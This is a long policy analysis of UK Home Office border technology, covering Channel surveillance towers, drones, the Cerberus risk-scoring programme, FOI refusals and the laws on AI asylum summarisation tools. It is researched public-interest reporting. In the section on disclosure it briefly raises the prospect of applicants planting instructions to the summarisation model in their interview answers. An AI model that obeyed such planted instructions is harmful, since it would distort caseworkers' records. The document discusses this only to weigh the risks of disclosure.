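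Older systems send raw radar and camera feeds to an operator, who must interpret them all. The Home Office says this can cause operators to miss threats or respond late. It wants software that manages the sensors itself, finds the small boats and shows them on one map. But the notice describes a service the Home Office hoped to buy, so it isn't evidence that the existing towers do this well.

#### What is known about the English towers

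Much of the public information about the towers comes from Samuel Storey, a researcher who combined FOI requests with online research and visits to the coast. Storey's *The UK's AI Borders*, written for the campaign group Migrants' Rights Network, lists eight towers operating between Hastings and Ramsgate in April 2025, including ones at Dungeness Lighthouse, Dover's coastguard centre and a golf club near Deal. Two more had been dismantled or moved. Hall also counts at least eight. Shado mag's *The dark data supply chain* reports that Storey found the towers still there in June 2026.

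The towers are 5.5 metres tall and can reportedly detect boats up to nine miles away. Their range depends on their location as well as their height. From a tower at sea level, a boat 1.25 metres high would disappear behind the horizon at just under eight miles. A tower on a 30-metre cliff could detect the same boat 16 miles away if its sensors were good enough.

A nine-mile range is still less than the Home Office asked for in its 2025 notice, which was coverage of UK waters out to 12 nautical miles (nearly 14 miles). The Channel is about 21 miles wide at its narrowest point, so a tower with a nine-mile range can't detect a dinghy that gets into trouble just off a French beach.

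The Home Office maintains that the towers don't collect, store or process personal data, shado mag reports. It also says that surveillance data isn't collected for asylum cases. This is plausible if a camera shows only a distant boat with indistinct figures, but less so if it can zoom in enough to show who is steering.

The Home Office has confirmed that courts have used information from its surveillance systems in criminal trials, but won't say which systems. If a tower's images have helped to identify a defendant, they very likely contain personal data. But the information used in those trials may have come from drones or aircraft instead.

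### Drones and satellites

On the report's web page, Chiusi lists "AI-powered drones and satellites" without explaining what the AI does. Software on a drone can usually search video for the shape of a boat or for warm bodies against cold water. It can then keep the camera pointed at the boat while the drone circles, and calculate the boat's position from the drone's location and the camera's angle. People can do this too, but they tire after hours of watching empty sea.

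Satellites are better at covering large areas than at following one boat, because most pass over and don't return for hours. Software can search a satellite image for vessels and compare them with the positions that ships broadcast. A vessel with no matching broadcast may be a smuggler's boat or a small yacht without a transponder. Inflatables are particularly difficult to detect. If each pixel covers ten metres, an eight-metre dinghy is smaller than one pixel, so the Home Office would need much sharper images.

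This is how such tools generally work, but it is much less clear whether the Home Office uses AI on satellite images of the Channel. In a 2026 notice, the Home Office asked for a service that would automatically detect and track small boats by combining land-based sensors with others "Beyond Visual Line of Sight". Those could include drones and perhaps satellites, but again the notice describes what the Home Office wants to buy.

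The evidence for drones is better. According to Sam, the Portuguese company Tekever said in 2021 that the Home Office was using its drones to help prevent illegal migration. CNN reported in 2023 that the Home Office also had access to two of Anduril's Ghost drones. When Storey asked about them, the Home Office said that it didn't hold the information and that Anduril was not contracted to provide them. Both accounts could be true, since the drones were reportedly part of a deal with the Ministry of Defence.

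CNN also examined the flight path of a drone that would have passed over an area where a small boat had sent a distress call. According to shado mag, the Home Office didn't answer when CNN asked why the rescue took so long when the department had so much AI technology. The case doesn't show that the software failed. The drone may never have detected the boat, or someone may have seen it but rescuers were slow to arrive.

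### Do the towers save lives?

The Home Office says it uses surveillance data to detect small boats and so reduce the risk to life at sea. An overloaded inflatable can sink quickly, so a surveillance tower that detects it earlier gives a lifeboat more time to reach it. A tower can also detect a boat when nobody on board has a working phone to call for help.

Critics respond that surveillance makes smugglers choose longer and more dangerous routes. The Home Office accepts part of this argument when it refuses to release details of the towers. It says smugglers could use the details to develop new tactics and routes, and that migrants might then be in "even greater jeopardy" because patrols would struggle to detect them.

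Sam goes too far in interpreting that statement as an acknowledgement that surveillance contributes to deaths. The Home Office is saying that avoiding the towers is dangerous, and the towers could still save people who don't avoid them. But the Home Office does assume that smugglers would change their routes if they knew enough about the towers. Some may have done so already, since Storey has published a map of the towers.

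We can't tell from the number of deaths whether the towers make crossings safer or more dangerous. About 41,000 people crossed the Channel in small boats in 2025 and 24 died trying, according to Migration Observatory figures cited by shado mag. That is about six deaths for every 10,000 arrivals. A record number died in 2024, when towers were also in place. But deaths also depend on the weather, how many passengers smugglers put in each boat and what French police do at the beaches. One sinking can account for most of a year's deaths, so a real effect of the towers could be impossible to see in the totals.

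#### The American investigation

Reporters have looked at this question more closely in the United States, where the government has many more towers. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an investigation for *MIT Technology Review* with the Times of San Diego, begins with José Morales Bernal, who walked into New Mexico on 8 April 2024. He was within range of three Anduril towers. Workers at a landfill spotted him before the Border Patrol did, and he was later found dead of exposure 360 feet (110 metres) from the nearest tower, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026).

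Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) describes how reporters compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the locations of nearly 600 surveillance towers. They spent 15 months on the project and interviewed more than 45 people. Texas has no public database of migrant deaths, so they asked sheriffs in 17 counties for records and got usable ones from 14. They located the towers using satellite images and maps from a project led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation.

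Newsroom America's *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that more than 1,050 people died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026. More than 110 of them died near modern autonomous towers that Anduril had built since 2021. Most of the 1,050 deaths did not occur in blind spots. It also cites a separate analysis of 138 cases in California, which estimated that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the places where remains were found.

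The reporters consider 1,050 an undercount because US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the towers, doesn't publish a full map of them. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) notes that the reporters also had to estimate when CBP installed each tower. Those estimates could also make the count too high, if some people died before the nearest tower was working.

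Current and former Border Patrol staff described several problems with the system. Some towers were broken, and there weren't always enough agents to respond to an alert even when the software worked. The software also sometimes classified groups of people as cattle, which is the only one of these problems that better object recognition would fix.

Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower doesn't mean the tower missed a detection. That is a fair point about any single death, since the tower may have raised an alert that nobody acted on. CBP said it evaluates the towers on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. It didn't list deaths separately, and the reporters' sources said the agency had never comprehensively audited deaths near the towers.

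The investigation gives good reason to doubt that a tower reliably leads to a rescue. It is weaker evidence on whether towers increase or reduce deaths overall, because it counts the people who died near them but not the people agents found in time. CBP also has reason to build towers where many people cross, and more people will die in those places even if the towers help.

Suppose 10,000 people cross a valley and 50 of them die. The government then builds a tower, and 2,000 people switch to a mountain route to avoid it. Of the 8,000 who still use the valley, 40 would die without rescue, but the tower helps agents save 20 of them. One in 50 people dies on the mountain route, which adds 40 deaths. Deaths in the valley have fallen from 50 to 20, but total deaths have risen from 50 to 60. If nobody had switched routes, the tower would have cut total deaths from 50 to 25. Deaths within the tower's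 range fall in both cases, so counting only those can't show whether total deaths rose or fell.

#### Why this doesn't settle the British case

Differences between the two borders could make the English towers better or worse at saving lives. The open sea has no hills to block a tower's view, though waves can still hide a boat. Someone lost in the desert may survive for hours or days after a tower detects them, but someone in cold water has much less time, so a fast response matters even more in the Channel.

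People in the desert also often try to avoid agents, who may arrest and remove them, whereas people on a sinking dinghy want rescuers to find them, and many phone for help. A tower adds nothing if the coastguard already knows where the boat is, but it could be vital if nobody on board can phone.

The American method would also be hard to repeat in the Channel, because the sea can carry a body far from where the person died, and someone who dies near the French coast may never have been within range of an English tower. Researchers would instead need the time and position of each emergency.

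The Home Office could provide better evidence by comparing the towers' alerts with coastguard records. For each boat in distress, it could check whether a tower detected the boat before anyone called for help, how long rescuers took to arrive and how many people survived. Records from periods when a tower was out of order would be especially useful, because the Home Office could see how quickly rescuers found boats without it. To see whether routes changed, the Home Office would also need French data on where boats set out.

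The Home Office could publish some of this, such as yearly totals of boats that a tower detected first, without giving smugglers anything useful. In March 2026 the ICO, the information regulator, ordered it to release some details about one tower, but those won't show whether the whole network saves lives.

### Cerberus

Cerberus, the Home Office's data analysis programme, is in the government's portfolio of major projects, so the department's most senior official has to assess whether it meets official standards for spending public money. The *Cerberus Project accounting officer assessment* (2022), the Home Office's summary of one such assessment, explains that Home Office Intelligence uses border data to identify serious threats and act on them. These assessments don't test how often the software flags the wrong traveller.

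The Cerberus programme is still running, or was recently. BAE Systems, a British defence company, had a development contract that ended in August 2025, according to the Home Office's *Cerberus Product Development and Associated Services* (2023). The Home Office's *Appointment as senior responsible owner for the CERBERUS programme* (2025) shows that a new official took charge in November 2025 and reports to the head of Border Force. Neither fact shows whether border officers already use the software or how well it works.

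These documents make Cerberus less secret than Chiusi's phrase "near-total secrecy" suggests. But he also argues that the public needs to know whether Cerberus uses fixed rules or machine learning in order to judge whether it automates racial profiling.

#### What "predictive" enforcement means

Border officers have long checked travellers against lists of wanted people. The Holyhead trials automate this kind of check. It can catch only people the authorities already know about, so a smuggler with a clean record will pass.

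Predictive enforcement tries to find such people from the details of their journey. A system might give a higher score to a lorry whose owner has just set up a company, or to a passenger who paid cash for a one-way ticket the day before travelling. Officers then search the lorries and question the passengers with the highest scores. Open Rights Group's *AI being embedded across immigration system in 'near total secrecy'* refers to this kind of prediction when it describes Cerberus as promising to defend the UK from "unknown threats".

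False alarms are a bigger problem here than at Holyhead, where an officer can usually find out whether a traveller is the person on the watchlist by checking their identity. Plenty of honest people buy a one-way ticket at the last minute, perhaps because a parent has died, and they have no document to prove that they aren't smugglers. A system that wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent travellers would still flag 10,000 in every million.

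#### Why the method matters

| | Fixed rules | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to a flag | Conditions that officials wrote | Patterns that the software learned from past cases |
| How nationality could affect the result | Officials include it, or choose a condition that is more common among some nationalities | The model uses it, or uses something closely linked to it |
| What an outside auditor would need | The rules and the results by nationality | The inputs, the training data and the results by nationality |
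| What happens with a new smuggling method | The system misses it until someone adds a rule | The system probably misses it, unless it looks unusual |

The last row casts doubt on the promise to detect unknown threats. Both methods can find a new person using an old trick, but a new trick is much harder to detect because past cases contain no examples of it. Developers can design a model to flag anything unusual, but most unusual journeys are innocent.

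Chiusi is right that the method matters for accountability. A court could ask the official responsible for a written rule to justify it, but retraining a model could change who gets flagged without any official deciding to make that change.

But knowing the method wouldn't answer his question about racial profiling. A rule to search everyone from a particular country is profiling even without machine learning, and a model trained without nationality data might still learn to use certain routes as a proxy for nationality. As with IPIC, the Home Office would need to publish the results by group, along with results for travellers whom officers stop at random, to show whether Cerberus does better than chance.

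## What remains undisclosed, and on what grounds?

The Home Office hasn't released the prompts for its asylum tools, the rules IPIC applies or the marriage tool's current criteria. Six of the ten systems Chiusi lists also appear to have no public error rate. He writes that officials routinely cite national security to block FOI requests, but in the known rulings on these systems, the Home Office mostly relied on other grounds, mainly harm to immigration control and the protection of policy-making.

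### How an FOI refusal works

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body normally has 20 working days to answer a request. It may refuse if an exemption covers the information or if finding it would cost too much. Most exemptions also require a public interest test, in which the body weighs the case for release against the case for secrecy. If the two are equal, it must release the information.

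These grounds matter most for immigration systems:

| Ground | What the public body must show | Public interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| National security (section 24) | Secrecy is required to safeguard national security | Yes |
| Security bodies (section 23) | The information came from, or relates to, a listed body such as MI5 or GCHQ | No |
| Law enforcement and immigration control (section 31) | Release would harm these, or would be likely to | Yes |
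| Government policy (section 35) | The information relates to forming or developing policy | Yes |
| Confidence (section 41) | Someone supplied the information in confidence and could sue over its release | No, though a court would consider the public interest if they sued |
| Commercial interests (section 43) | Release would harm someone's commercial interests, or would be likely to | Yes |
| Cost limit (section 12) | Finding the information would cost a government department more than £600, or 24 hours of staff time | No |

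The Act doesn't define national security. According to an ICO decision, the tribunal that hears FOI appeals has taken guidance from a House of Lords case about deporting a foreign national. Section 24 applies only to information that section 23 doesn't cover. But a department may cite both sections without saying which applies, to avoid revealing whether a security body was involved. The requester then can't tell whether anyone had to weigh the public interest.

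A department may also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the information. In August 2025 the ICO rejected part of one such refusal by the Home Office, about the systems in which it stores information on the drone sightings that closed Gatwick Airport in 2018. In February 2026 the ICO let the Home Office withhold information about those systems on national security grounds. The case did not concern immigration, but it shows that a requester who learns that information exists may still be refused it.

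A requester can challenge a refusal in up to four stages:

1. The public body reviews its own decision.
2. The ICO considers a complaint. It can read the withheld material and order its release.
3. The First-tier Tribunal hears an appeal, which either side has 28 days to bring.
4. The Upper Tribunal hears any further appeal on points of law.

The request about IPIC took almost 13 months to get through the first two stages. The requester wrote to the Home Office on 18 October 2023. The Home Office answered within three weeks but completed its internal review late, in March 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office then had to issue a formal notice to get the withheld documents and the Home Office's response to the complaint. It ruled in favour of the Home Office on 11 November 2024.

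The requester still gained by complaining, because in October 2024, while the ICO was investigating, the Home Office released more of its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and, for the first time, parts of the IPIC user guides. The ICO ruled only on the passages that were still withheld, so counting rulings alone underestimates how much people have obtained.

Requesters also have to argue without seeing the evidence against them. The Home Office gave the ICO specific examples of harmful details in the IPIC documents, but the ICO couldn't repeat them without disclosing those details. Separately, in the marriage case, the Upper Tribunal held that the First-tier Tribunal had no power to decide on one of Public Law Project's requests because the ICO had overlooked it.

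People can also make a subject access request for the data an organisation holds about them. The ICO suggested this route in its IPIC ruling. Samuel Storey, who researches the Channel towers, hopes people who crossed in small boats will use it to find out where images of them went. He worries that the Home Office will refuse because it maintains that the towers collect no personal data, shado mag reports.

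### Which grounds has the Home Office used?

The Home Office used section 31, which covers law enforcement and immigration control, to withhold parts of the IPIC documents and most of the marriage tool's criteria. For IPIC it relied on the lower threshold, that harm "would be likely". In March 2026 the ICO (2026) also allowed it to use section 31 to withhold information about how the national border operates. The Home Office had already answered one part of that request, about whether it uses a single national IT platform.

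In June 2026 the ICO let the Home Office withhold further material from the pilots of the asylum tools under section 35, which covers government policy. It also accepted that some of the information was confidential. In December 2025 it had upheld a section 35 refusal to release any DPIA for Strategic Facial Matching, another of the Home Office's face recognition projects. Officials used similar reasoning when they told Lighthouse Reports that they needed a "safe space" to discuss the facial age estimation tests.

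Officials need some privacy to discuss options frankly, but this argument is weaker once they have made a decision. By the time of the June ruling, every caseworker had been able to use Asylum Policy Search (APS) for 11 months and Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) for six weeks. The ICO judges a refusal by the circumstances at the time of the refusal, which may explain the ruling. The Act also removes this protection from statistics used to inform a policy decision once the government has made that decision. A new request for the pilot's figures might therefore do better, at least for those that aren't confidential.

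The Home Office has also refused many requests on cost grounds. Illingworth counts ten FOI requests behind ORG's work on the asylum tools and writes that the Home Office refused five of them for this reason. A cost refusal doesn't mean that releasing the information would do any harm. In *Home Office* (2018), for example, the ICO upheld a cost refusal for figures on how many suspected sham marriages the Home Office had investigated in 2014–15 and 2015–16. openDemocracy later obtained similar figures for 2016 to 2022, perhaps because the Home Office had started keeping better records.

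The towers come closest to Chiusi's description. Storey told shado mag that officials consistently cited security when they withheld information, and also cited the commercial interests of the companies involved. But in the refusal that Storey quotes at length, the Home Office argued that smugglers could use the details to plan crossings, which is closer to the law enforcement exemption than to the national security one. Storey had to complain to the ICO nine times about delays and inadequate responses from public bodies.

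Chiusi may have seen national security refusals that never reached the ICO, perhaps about Cerberus. Many requesters give up without complaining, so published rulings are an incomplete record of refusals. Still, the rulings suggest that "routinely" is too strong a word for refusals about the immigration tools. The difference matters because requesters can more easily challenge a prediction about how smugglers would behave than a claim about national security.

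### The register of algorithms

Under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), departments are also supposed to publish information about their algorithmic tools without waiting for a request. Since early 2024, they have had to file a public record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts with the public directly. The requirement now covers some other public bodies, such as those that provide front-line services. A record explains what a tool does, how staff use it, what data it needs and what the risks are. Departments can withhold information on grounds similar to the FOI exemptions, including national security.

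On 23 October 2026 the register had one Home Office entry, about visitor visas, according to Illingworth. None of the ten systems on Chiusi's list had an entry. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had all registered their summarising tools, so the format works for software like ACS.

The Home Office says that development of its asylum tools began before the standard became mandatory, and that records "are being completed retrospectively". The first claim is plausible for ACS, since its pilot began in May 2024. But it doesn't explain why APS still had no record 15 months after every caseworker got the tool. Filing a record shouldn't take long, because the Home Office has already described both tools in its published evaluation.

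The Home Office says it is completing the records, which suggests it also accepts that the asylum tools belong on the register. The absence of IPIC and the marriage tool is harder to interpret. The Home Office may be late with those too, may think the requirement doesn't cover them, or may have decided that they are exempt.

### What is known about each system

| System | Published | Obtained by request, leak or outside research | Refused, and why | Not publicly known |
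|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | Pilot evaluation; ministers' answers | Results of 203 checks; how specialists mark summaries; redacted DPIA | Prompts, training and testing details (ORG's summaries give no ground); more pilot material (policy, confidence) | Prompts; content of staff training; unredacted DPIA; number of summaries produced |
| APS | Pilot evaluation; ministers' answers | Redacted DPIA | As for ACS | Prompts; content of staff training; unredacted DPIA; number of answers and summaries produced; error rate |
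| Facial age estimation | Guide; timetable; supplier; US tests of the supplier's algorithm | Leaked report on the Home Office's own test | Test report ("safe space" for debate) | Accuracy at the border; any safety margin |
| IPIC | Description quoted in the ICO's ruling | Redacted DPIA, manuals and training guide; equality assessment | Rest of those documents (immigration control) | The rules; all the decisions it affects; results by nationality |
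| Mobile phone searches | Search powers in the 2025 Act | – | – | Whether officers use AI for this, and how often it is wrong |
| "Sham" marriage flags | Guidance that mentions "risk profiles" | Red lights by nationality; three of the original eight criteria; number of investigations | Other criteria (law enforcement) | The six current criteria; confirmed shams by nationality |
| Live facial recognition | Trial results; policy; equality assessment | – | Home Office wouldn't explain the February arrests to The Detail | Share of people on the watchlist whom the cameras miss |
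| Drones and satellites | Notices to suppliers | Reports of two Anduril drones | Home Office said it held no information on those drones | Whether AI analyses satellite images of the Channel |
| Surveillance towers | Notices to suppliers; some contract details | Locations; contract value | Locations and contracts (smugglers could benefit; commercial interests) | How many boats the towers detect first, and how many they miss |
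| Cerberus | Summaries of spending assessments; contract notice; appointment letter | – | – | Whether it uses fixed rules or machine learning; how often it flags the wrong person |

*A dash means no known example. It doesn't mean that nobody has asked.*

#### The missing details on ACS and APS

According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office refused an FOI request for the ACS prompts, the instructions on what the model should include. Illingworth tried to rebuild the prompt and ran his version a hundred times to see how the summaries varied. This can show how much a model's summaries vary in general, but the real prompt might contain a request his version left out, or a warning against a mistake his version allowed.

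The public record on training is little better. Open Rights Group writes in its June briefing that when MPs asked about training, a minister cited a general learning package called "AI for all" without giving its content, its length or how staff are assessed. In its October briefing, the group also complains that ministers' letters and FOI responses give conflicting accounts of the training. It therefore isn't clear whether anyone teaches caseworkers to look for omissions.

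In April 2026, Mike Tapp, a junior Home Office minister, told MPs that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish the DPIAs. ORG wrote in June that the Home Office had published neither, and in October that it had disclosed them only with redactions. A redacted DPIA can still be useful, but readers can't check whether the Home Office considered a particular risk if the relevant passage is blacked out.

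The number of summaries is probably the easiest of these details to provide, since the Home Office should be able to count the documents its software generates. Publishing that number would replace the rough estimates of how many summaries specialists check, and it wouldn't help anyone deceive a caseworker. According to Bot Mutiny, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout. Those evaluations would be an obvious place to include the number.

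#### Documents that raise new questions

According to a story on Newswav, the Home Office said in an FOI response that it had tested technology from seven companies, including Cognitec, its supplier for facial age estimation. But the leaked test report doesn't name the algorithms, so outsiders still can't tell which results are Cognitec's.

The Home Office's marriage guidance, *Marriage and civil partnership referral and investigation scheme*, has a similar gap. It states that officials compare couples with "intelligence- and evidence-based risk profiles" but does not describe the profiles' contents.

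### The researcher whom authorities allegedly pressed

Chiusi alleges that, in at least one case, the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings. His public summary and the Open Rights Group press release don't name the researcher or the authority, describe the findings, or mention whether the researcher withdrew them.

There is no good reason to assume that Storey is the person. He published tower locations that the Home Office had refused to release, but his own article and his interview with shado mag describe refusals and delays, not pressure to withdraw anything.

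How serious the allegation is depends largely on the details. If an official accidentally released a document containing people's names and addresses, asking a researcher to take it down could be reasonable. Pressing someone to retract an accurate but embarrassing finding would be much worse, and could discourage others from publishing. ORG's wording is compatible with either. A single case also couldn't show that the authorities do this regularly.

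### Is it "near-total secrecy"?

The phrase is wrong if it means that the public knows almost nothing about these systems. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* attributes the ACS pilot's 9% figure to documents that Foxglove obtained through FOI, but the Home Office's published evaluation also includes it. Critics went on to use that figure against the department more often than any other, so the department was probably not trying to hide everything.

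Ministers' answers to MPs, including two by Norris on error rates and quality checks, are public, though some are unsatisfactory. The redacted IPIC manuals are also public, as attachments to Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). So is an official summary of the October 2024 accounting officer assessment of Cerberus, which ORG links to in the press release where it calls the project "obscure", but the summary covers spending rather than accuracy.

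Chiusi's phrase is much closer to the truth about how well the systems work. The six systems with no public error rate are APS, IPIC, phone searches, drones and satellites, the towers, and Cerberus. Public knowledge of the marriage tool and of the checks on ACS since its rollout comes mainly from FOI requests. The Home Office's own results for facial age estimation became public through a leak. Holyhead is the main exception, since the Home Office published the number of faces scanned and the number of alerts for each trial there.

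Secrecy about a tool's performance is a more serious problem than secrecy about how it works, because people can only guess from a prompt how well the tool performs. Knowing that 22% of the sampled summaries failed, they can ask whether the Home Office should keep using ACS, even if they haven't seen its prompt.

### Would disclosure help people evade controls?

The government's main argument for secrecy is that people could avoid enforcement if they knew how it worked. In the IPIC case, the Home Office also told the ICO that the details could reveal unannounced enforcement operations. It objected in particular to revealing "what barriers exist for a person".

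This argument is strong for details that people could act on. If people learned that IPIC gives low priority to anyone without a passport, some might destroy theirs. A smuggler who knew when a tower was switched off for repairs could send boats that night. The argument is also strong for the names on the Holyhead watchlist and the exact conditions that make Cerberus flag a lorry.

The requester in the IPIC case replied that people could exploit such details only if they knew how much weight each factor carried and could control the factors. This is a good argument for releasing the list of actions that IPIC can recommend, but a weaker one for releasing the rules. Someone who learned that a pending claim lowers their priority could see the advantage of making one without knowing its exact weight.

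The argument for withholding information is weak where people can find it anyway. Some of the towers stand close to public paths, so a smuggler could find them as Storey did. Releasing the towers' locations would save a gang a trip to the coast, but releasing their true range and blind spots would help it far more. Knowing that Anduril's first contract was worth about £16 million would not help a gang, and the Home Office had published details of that contract by the time it ended.

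The case for withholding information is weaker still for figures on how well the systems work. An adult can't look younger by learning that an algorithm has an average error of 2.5 years. Staff training materials for ACS would show whether caseworkers learn to check summaries properly, and it is hard to see how an applicant could exploit them. Knowing whether Cerberus uses fixed rules or machine learning wouldn't show a traveller how to avoid it.

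The ACS prompts are a closer case. An applicant who knew that the model had to list dates and places might make sure to mention them, but honest applicants should do that anyway. Knowing the prompt could also make it easier to plant an instruction to the model in interview answers, though the attempt would be visible in the transcript that the caseworker is supposed to read. The Home Office could withhold any passages that protect against such attempts and release the instructions on which facts to include.

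Deciding whether to publish results by nationality is harder still. If they showed that Cerberus rarely flagged travellers from one country, a gang could recruit couriers there. But without those results, outsiders can't tell whether the system treats some nationalities unfairly. The Home Office could reduce the risk by publishing yearly figures after a delay and combining small groups. For the marriage tool, it has already released red-light rates by nationality while keeping most of the criteria secret.

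## Which laws apply, and is there a gap?

At least four bodies of law already apply to the Home Office's tools, although Chiusi writes of a "regulatory vacuum": data protection, equality law, the public law rules on fair decisions, and the European Convention on Human Rights. Lawyers advising ORG think the two asylum tools probably breach some of these laws, though only a court could settle that. The law is weakest in two places. No regulator has to approve a tool before it goes live, and the specific safeguards for automated decisions may not apply when an official formally takes the decision.

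### Data protection

The UK GDPR, the main data protection law, applies whenever a tool processes information about an identifiable person. The organisation using the tool must handle the data fairly and openly, keep it accurate, explain why it is using it, and let people see their data and correct mistakes. If the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the organisation must first carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), though it doesn't have to publish it. The law gives extra protection to "special category" data, such as a person's religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, which asylum interviews often contain.

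The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". An interview summary that leaves out a second detention could therefore be inaccurate even if every sentence in it is true. But accuracy depends partly on what the data is for, and organisations only have to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate. The Home Office could argue that a summary is only an aid to reading an accurate transcript.

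The Home Office can also use an immigration exemption, which lifts many of these rights where applying them would probably harm immigration control. Open Rights Group's joint opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, explains that the government amended an earlier version of the exemption after ORG and the campaign group the3million challenged it in court. The lawyers can't see how the exemption could justify hiding an interview summary. That seems right, since the applicant can already get the transcript. The exemption is more plausible for IPIC, because someone who learned they were near the top of a removals list might disappear.

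#### Automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on decisions that software takes alone. Previously, an organisation could automate a decision with a serious effect on someone only in limited circumstances, for instance with the person's explicit consent. Now it generally can if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a human reconsider it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special category data.

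These safeguards for automated decisions apply only when there is no "meaningful human involvement". The Home Office says that a caseworker decides every asylum claim, that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that an officer will always decide a person's age. If those officials are meaningfully involved, the safeguards don't apply.

Whether human involvement is meaningful depends on how officials work. They are meaningfully involved if they open the file, consider IPIC's recommendation and feel free to reject it. An official who accepts 100 recommendations in an hour probably isn't doing this, but the person affected would struggle to prove it. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), from the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, says the mere presence of a human isn't enough and calls for clearer and stronger rules.

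The general duties of accuracy, fairness and openness apply even when a human decides. But the duty to explain the purposes of processing doesn't clearly require the Home Office to name the software. The Home Office could argue that it meets this duty by telling applicants that it will use their data to decide their claims.

### Equality law

The Equality Act 2010 bans direct discrimination, such as treating someone worse because of their race, and unjustified indirect discrimination. But as the lawyers point out, many of its provisions don't apply to immigration. Ministers can, for example, authorise officials to treat people differently because of their nationality. A red rating based on nationality might be lawful for a visa application even though it would be unlawful for a bank loan. A court could have ruled on those limits in the challenge to the visa streaming tool, but the Home Office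 withdrew the tool first.

Public bodies must also consider how their work affects equality. This public sector equality duty was central to the case brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face South Wales Police had scanned. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached the duty because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court didn't need to find that the software was biased.

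The judges described the duty as one of process, not outcome. The Home Office must therefore investigate whether a tool could discriminate, but if it finds a difference between groups, it may still use the tool after properly considering the problem. A leaked Home Office test of facial age estimation found larger errors for people from sub-Saharan Africa. That test could help the department show that it investigated, but a court would then want to know what officials did about the result.

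Parliament also removed part of the duty for immigration work. The Home Office doesn't have to consider how to advance equality of opportunity between nationalities, ethnic groups, religions or ages, though it must still consider how to eliminate unlawful discrimination.

### Public law

Judges have developed rules for how public bodies take decisions, whether or not they use software. Four of them matter most for immigration tools:

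- **Inquiry.** Officials must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a 1977 case about schools.
- **Relevant evidence.** The person deciding must consider everything that matters and ignore what doesn't.
- **Accuracy.** A decision can be unlawful if it depends on an important factual mistake that made it unfair.
- **Procedural fairness.** People may have a right to know what the decision-maker is relying on and to respond to it.

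Courts apply these rules strictly in asylum cases, because a mistake can send someone back to persecution. The lawyers write that judges expect the reasons for a decision to show that the caseworker properly considered every factor in the applicant's favour, and that a caseworker can't meet this duty by relying on an AI tool to consider a fact for them.

Judicial review is mainly a way to challenge how an official reached a decision, and the judge doesn't usually decide the asylum claim itself. The claimant must normally act within three months, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know that a tool was involved. Most people who lose an asylum claim appeal to a tribunal instead, where the judge considers the evidence afresh and may never need to look at the summary.

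### The European Convention on Human Rights

The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for the Home Office to breach Convention rights. Article 3 bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, with no exceptions. It also forbids the UK from sending someone to a country where they face a real risk of such treatment, so officials must assess that risk independently and rigorously. The lawyers accept that a caseworker can use AI to help assess the risk if there are good safeguards, but say AI could not lawfully decide asylum claims itself.

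Article 8, the right to private and family life, matters more for phones, cameras and databases. The government can interfere with this right for a legitimate aim, such as immigration control, but only under clear rules and only as far as is proportionate. The 2022 ruling against blanket phone seizures was based partly on Article 8.

The European Court of Human Rights has held that the right to a fair trial in Article 6 doesn't cover decisions on whether a foreign national may enter or stay in a country. An asylum applicant who wants to see an AI summary would therefore have to rely on other rules.

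#### Live facial recognition

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition. The police rely on their general powers, within the limits of human rights, data protection and equality law. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal accepted that a force could use those powers, but found that South Wales Police's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

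The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in 2023. Police in Moscow had used facial recognition to find a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest on the metro, and the court ruled that this breached his right to private life.

The Holyhead trials look stronger on both points in the Bridges ruling, because the Home Office has published a policy, kept the watchlist narrow and chosen the port based on intelligence. But immigration officers get most of their powers from immigration Acts, not from the general police powers in the Bridges case. A court might have to decide whether those Acts allow officers to scan everyone who walks through a port, and whether two matches justify scanning 10,264 faces.

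Between December 2025 and February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a new legal framework for the use of facial recognition and similar technology in law enforcement, so a specific law may follow. Its effect at Holyhead would depend largely on whether it covered immigration officers as well as the police.

### What the lawyers concluded about the asylum tools

Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson signed the joint opinion on 22 February 2026, and ORG published it in March. They had only public information, and their conclusions vary in strength:

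| Duty | Conclusion | Main facts | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Significant risk of a breach | No measured error rate for APS; limited testing for bias; no sign that officials compared alternatives | How much testing is enough |
| Relevant evidence | Significant risk of a breach | Summaries filter the evidence; few known safeguards to make caseworkers read all of it | What caseworkers read in practice |
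| Accuracy of decisions | Significant risk of decisions based on mistakes | 9% of ACS pilot summaries inaccurate; 5% of APS pilot users not confident in it | Whether a mistake in a summary affected a decision |
| Procedural fairness | Not telling applicants is likely to be unlawful | Applicants don't learn about the tools or see the summaries | Whether they have a right to see a caseworker's aid |
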